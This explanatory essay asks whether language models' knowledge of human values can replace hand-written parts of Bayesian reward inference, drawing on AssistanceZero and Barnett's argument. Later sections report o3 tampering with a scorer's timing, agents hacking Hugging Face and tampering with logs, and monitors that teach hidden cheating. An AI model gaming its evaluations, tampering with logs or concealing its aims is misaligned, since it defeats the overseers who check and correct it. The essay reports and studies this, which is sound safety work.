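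This approach avoids fully updated deference because the agent's reason to ask doesn't disappear as it learns what people want. But designers have to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. In the gridworld, lava was new to the original agent, but the added layer trained on maps that contained it, with a penalty of 50 for entering it. In the original problem, Alice hadn't thought of lava, so she couldn't have written that penalty. The game also gives people no way to override an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati left out an override to study what makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to, and they assume the agent is cooperative rather than trying to escape control.

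## Whether knowledge learned from human text can replace the hand-written parts

Alice hadn't thought of lava, but other people have written a great deal about it. A robot can use a language model trained on their writing to avoid it. The strongest recent reply to sceptics of reward inference is that, if a language model has learned from text what people want and what they tend to forget, designers may no longer need to write the prior, the features or the designer model by hand.

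### The house of cards

Around 2015, when Dragan first worried about a cleaning robot destroying a house of cards, no language model could be used to work out that the robot should spare it. Shah, then one of her students, treated a house of cards that was still standing as evidence that people had been stepping around it. Suppose it had a 90% chance of surviving the day if the people in the room valued it and a 10% chance if they didn't. A robot that initially thought there was a 50% chance they valued it would be 90% sure after seeing it still standing. But someone had to tell the robot what a house of cards is and how people walk around rooms.

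By 2024, Google's Gemini could make that judgement from a description of the situation, although nobody had written a feature for houses of cards.

The choice of prior matters because the order to clean gives the robot almost no evidence about whether its owner values the house of cards, so its posterior is almost the same as its prior. Suppose knocking the cards down saves the robot 1 point of effort, and the owner loses 50 points if she values them. Under a simplicity prior with odds of 1,024 to 1 against her caring, her expected loss is about 0.05 points, so the robot knocks them down. If the prior instead comes from a language model that assigns a 98% probability to her caring, her expected loss is 49 points, so the robot cleans around them.

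### Barnett's challenge to the older arguments

Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that such answers should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. His main target is MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used Disney's *Fantasia* as an example. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail at tasks like this, because they usually do what people mean.

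The debate became confused because people can mean several things by "the AI has learned human values". Barnett separates three:

- The AI understands what people value, but might lie about it or stay silent.
- People have a function they can query, which tells them how good an outcome is.
- The AI is motivated to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

He claims progress on the middle one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could use plain language to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

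The usual reply is that an AI can know what people value without pursuing it, and that getting it to pursue those values was always the hard part. Soares has said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than choosing the goal. Barnett accepts that motivation is a separate problem, but he cites older writing in which MIRI researchers also treated specifying values as difficult. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

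Barnett's point is particularly relevant to Bayesian reward inference. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody could state a short rule for recovering human values. "Ask the language model how good this outcome is" is a short rule, and an agent with an explicit reward component could use it. The gap between knowing human values and pursuing them is much smaller in such an agent, because the programmers connect the planner to whatever reward the inference produces.

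Defenders of the older argument can still object that a model's sensible answers to moral questions don't show that its ratings are safe to maximise, because a powerful planner may find outcomes that the model wrongly rates highly. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand much better moral judgement than people have. Human-level judgement is a fair standard for an adviser, but probably too low for a function that a far more capable agent maximises, since nobody has shown that an average person's judgements would be safe to maximise either.

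### Where the knowledge could enter

A language model could supply the prior by estimating how likely people are to want something before the agent sees any evidence about a particular person. But getting a stable estimate is difficult. Dragan describes asking a model whether, if giving people good lives were too costly, it would do something that only made them think they were happy. The model said no when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, on the grounds that the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when she asked for only a yes or no.

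Whether this matters depends on the decision. In the cleaning example, the robot should spare the house of cards if the probability that its owner cares is above 2%, so estimates of 95% and 10% lead to the same choice. In Alice's gardens, the quiet route scores 2 points lower but avoids a possible noise penalty of 3 points. The robot takes it only if the probability that she minds noise is above 67%, so the same two estimates would lead to opposite choices. Designers could ask the model in many wordings and treat the disagreement as uncertainty, but they would have to choose the wordings and decide how to combine the answers. Dragan calls asking the model a promising direction that needs more work. Her example is a single demonstration from 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

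A language model could also propose features. Asked what a person steering a robot across a lawn might care about, it would probably list wet grass, flower beds and noise. Adding each feature gives some new rewards a nonzero prior, so evidence can then raise their probability. The robot still has to measure these features, and a suggestion like wet grass is little use if it can't detect moisture. Long lists also take a lot of computation to search, since twenty features that can each matter or not already give about a million combinations.

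The third possibility is to use a language model as the designer model, by asking it how likely someone with a given intended reward would be to write a given proxy. People have written many reviews, complaints and bug reports about what they asked for and what they turned out to want, so a language model may have learned that designers often forget noise. The standard formula gives Alice's proxy a probability of 88% if she doesn't mind noise and 27% if she does. Suppose a language model raises the 27% to 85%, and also estimates that 90% of people mind a robot under a bedroom window. The table shows the robot's estimate of the probability that Alice minds noise after ten proxies that ignore it.

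| Prior that she minds noise | Standard formula | Language model as designer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (hand-written) | 0.0007% | 41% |
| 90% (from the language model) | 0.006% | 86% |

Only the robot with both improvements takes the quiet route. A better prior has almost no effect by itself, because the standard formula treats Alice's forgetfulness as overwhelming evidence. If the robot has only the better designer model, it is too unsure to change its route.

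The improvement has a drawback if Alice really doesn't mind noise. Her ten proxies hardly count, so the robot keeps taking the long way round. It is relying mostly on a language model's predictions about people in general, with little input from the person it works for. This helps when she has forgotten something, but it does harm when her preferences are unusual. She could correct the robot by telling it that she thought about the noise, provided its designer model treats such a remark as strong evidence.

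To infer a reward using a model trained to predict text, someone also has to supply normative assumptions about which statements express values and which are mistakes. People write about what they want, what they think they should want and what they want others to believe about them, and the model learns all of this.

### How far explicit inference has scaled

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built, shows how much of the inference a neural network can learn. Its network predicts the block type at each location separately, so it doesn't need a list of possible houses. A planner then chooses moves from those predictions.

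Separating prediction from action was essential. The team also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn both together from the shared reward. Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Even with a carefully engineered reward, it built only about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped PPO, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by preventing the human from building.

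The experiment also compares hand-written and learned models of people. The team recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them with an experienced helper, and trained and tested eight such models on the recordings. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts what people do next, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people playing alone | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
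|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation of all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| The same imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | not applicable | 80% | 95% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the PPO model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of about one in 200,000, compared with about 15% for the imitation model. The PPO model also built much faster than people. The imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it finished too little. The combined models were nearly as accurate and built at a realistic pace. Assistants trained with the combined models generally helped most, and those trained with purely reward-based models did worst.

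These results support learning the designer model, but the team could learn it only because they knew the players' goals. They gave each player a blueprint and assumed that the player wanted to build it. Human text is rarely labelled with the writer's true goal.

In the user study, each of 16 people built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with a human expert, with AssistanceZero and with an assistant trained by imitation. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, for example by removing the other wrong blocks after a player broke one or two. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert as sizeable.

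Another comparison is closer to how companies train language models. The team trained a network on 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a language model learns to predict text. Used as an assistant, the network reduced the number of actions the simulated builder took only from 245 to 240. The number was 241 after the network was trained further on recordings of the expert helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero. Predicting the builder's actions was of little use without a way to turn the predictions into helpful actions. However, the network had only a few recordings of the expert to learn from, so the result may underestimate what imitation can do with more data.

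Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to chat assistants. Designers would collect many task descriptions, and a language model would play a user who wants help with one of the tasks. The assistant wouldn't see the description, so it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. Another language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so fooling the simulated user wouldn't earn a reward.

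That protection depends on the judge catching flaws that the simulated user misses. If each misses 10% of serious flaws and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the same language model plays both roles, it may miss the same 10% in each. Separately trained models would help only to the extent that their errors differ. The protection is much better in programming, where the judge could run hidden tests, though someone has to write tests that cover what users want.

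Researchers are also exploring alternatives to reward inference. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists five recent works, including AssistanceZero and a paper by Dragan and others on assisting people without inferring rewards.

### Nobody writes the learned program

Shah's objection, that nothing in deep learning makes a trained network reason about what people want, applies less to AssistanceZero, whose designers gave it a separate output for the goal and a planner that uses it. But when they switched the planner off and let the network choose each move directly, the assistant and the simulated builder completed 80.2% of the house, compared with 79.8% with the planner. The builder needed 158 actions in both cases. A network can therefore take over the behaviour of an explicit procedure, which makes the assistant faster, but the code then no longer shows how it decides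 what to do.

The network still seems to learn from what the player has done. When the team removed the parts that remember earlier moves, the assistant's contribution fell from about 25% of the house to roughly zero. Inference requires memory, but rules of thumb such as "when the player breaks a block, break its neighbours" could use it too. Such rules might match Bayesian inference in every house in the training set and fail in an unusual one. If an assistant passed all of 10,000 random tests, its designers could be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time in similar situations, but they would learn very little about how often it fails in different ones.

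Dragan describes how a language model could come to pursue the wrong goal even after learning what the right one is. To predict what people write, it may learn to infer their goals and plan towards them. Later reinforcement learning could then redirect that planning towards whatever earns good ratings, even if it weren't powerful enough to create a planner from scratch. The model's behaviour would look fine in training if good ratings and good results coincided there.

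### Models that know they are cheating

Tests of real models have also found this gap between knowledge and behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, reports an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, and a scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer and measured its speed. Instead of solving the task, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already calculated and prevented the scorer from measuring the true running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time.

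Reward hacking was rare in one large set of tasks, at 0.7% of runs. It was more than 43 times as common in a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. On another task, METR tried telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR says it may have noticed that the scenario was contrived. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that users wanted it to do what METR counted as cheating.

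People who attempted the same tasks could earn money by scoring well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR suggests that the models learned to cheat because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and its tests resemble the environments used for that training. This doesn't show that Bayesian inference fails, because o3 wasn't designed to treat its score as evidence about a hidden reward. A proponent could reasonably cite the cheating as a reason to design agents that way, since an agent that tried to work out what whoever wrote the scoring code wanted would already have had the right answer.

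Connecting the answer to the agent's behaviour is difficult. A developer could reward the agent whenever a language model classifies its plan as matching the user's intention, but training would then favour plans that get this classification whether or not it is correct. METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring function instead, and notes that o3's cheating is much easier to find because the model describes its methods openly.

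Dragan expects better knowledge of human values to make a misaligned agent more deceptive. An agent that believed people wanted its plan would have no reason to hide it, so they would have many chances to object. An agent that knows they would object has to conceal what it does to pursue its goal on a large scale. Knowledge of human values therefore helps if the agent adopts those values as its goal, but is dangerous if the agent uses it to predict when people will intervene.

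The problem continued after o3. In a progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and separately by what it did to avoid detection. Later that summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on a security test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This suggests that they expected the scorer to reject the cheats. One agent recognised another's uploads as malicious and declined to take part, so such knowledge sometimes affects what an agent does.

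### Beyond what people have written

A language model knows about houses of cards because people have written about them, or about similar things that are slow to build and easy to ruin. An agent far smarter than its designers would also need to judge plans that nobody has described. Some of these plans would cause familiar harm in an unfamiliar way. A model trained only on writing from 1920 might have approved of asbestos insulation. But that writing also showed that people don't want lung disease, so an agent that could predict what asbestos does to lungs would have had enough information to reject it. Learned knowledge and greater capability work best together in such cases, because the agent can predict a plan's consequences and use the model to judge whether people would want them.

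Other plans would produce outcomes that familiar values don't settle. Suppose an agent could merge two people's memories into one mind. Everything written about death, marriage and friendship might be relevant, but people who agree about all the ordinary cases could still disagree about whether the merger kills both people or saves them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between learning fundamental human values and learning surface-level preferences. Two models could give the same answers about everything people have already discussed but different answers about the merger, because only one had learned why people gave those answers.

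A language model will usually answer anyway. If its answers change with the wording of the question, the agent at least has a reason to be cautious and ask people. But consistent answers may reflect either a principle people would endorse or an assumption common in the training text, and people who have never faced such a choice can't easily tell the agent which. In Dragan's example, a model changed its answer about making people feel happy without improving their lives. That question is closer to this kind of choice than to whether a robot should knock over a house of cards.
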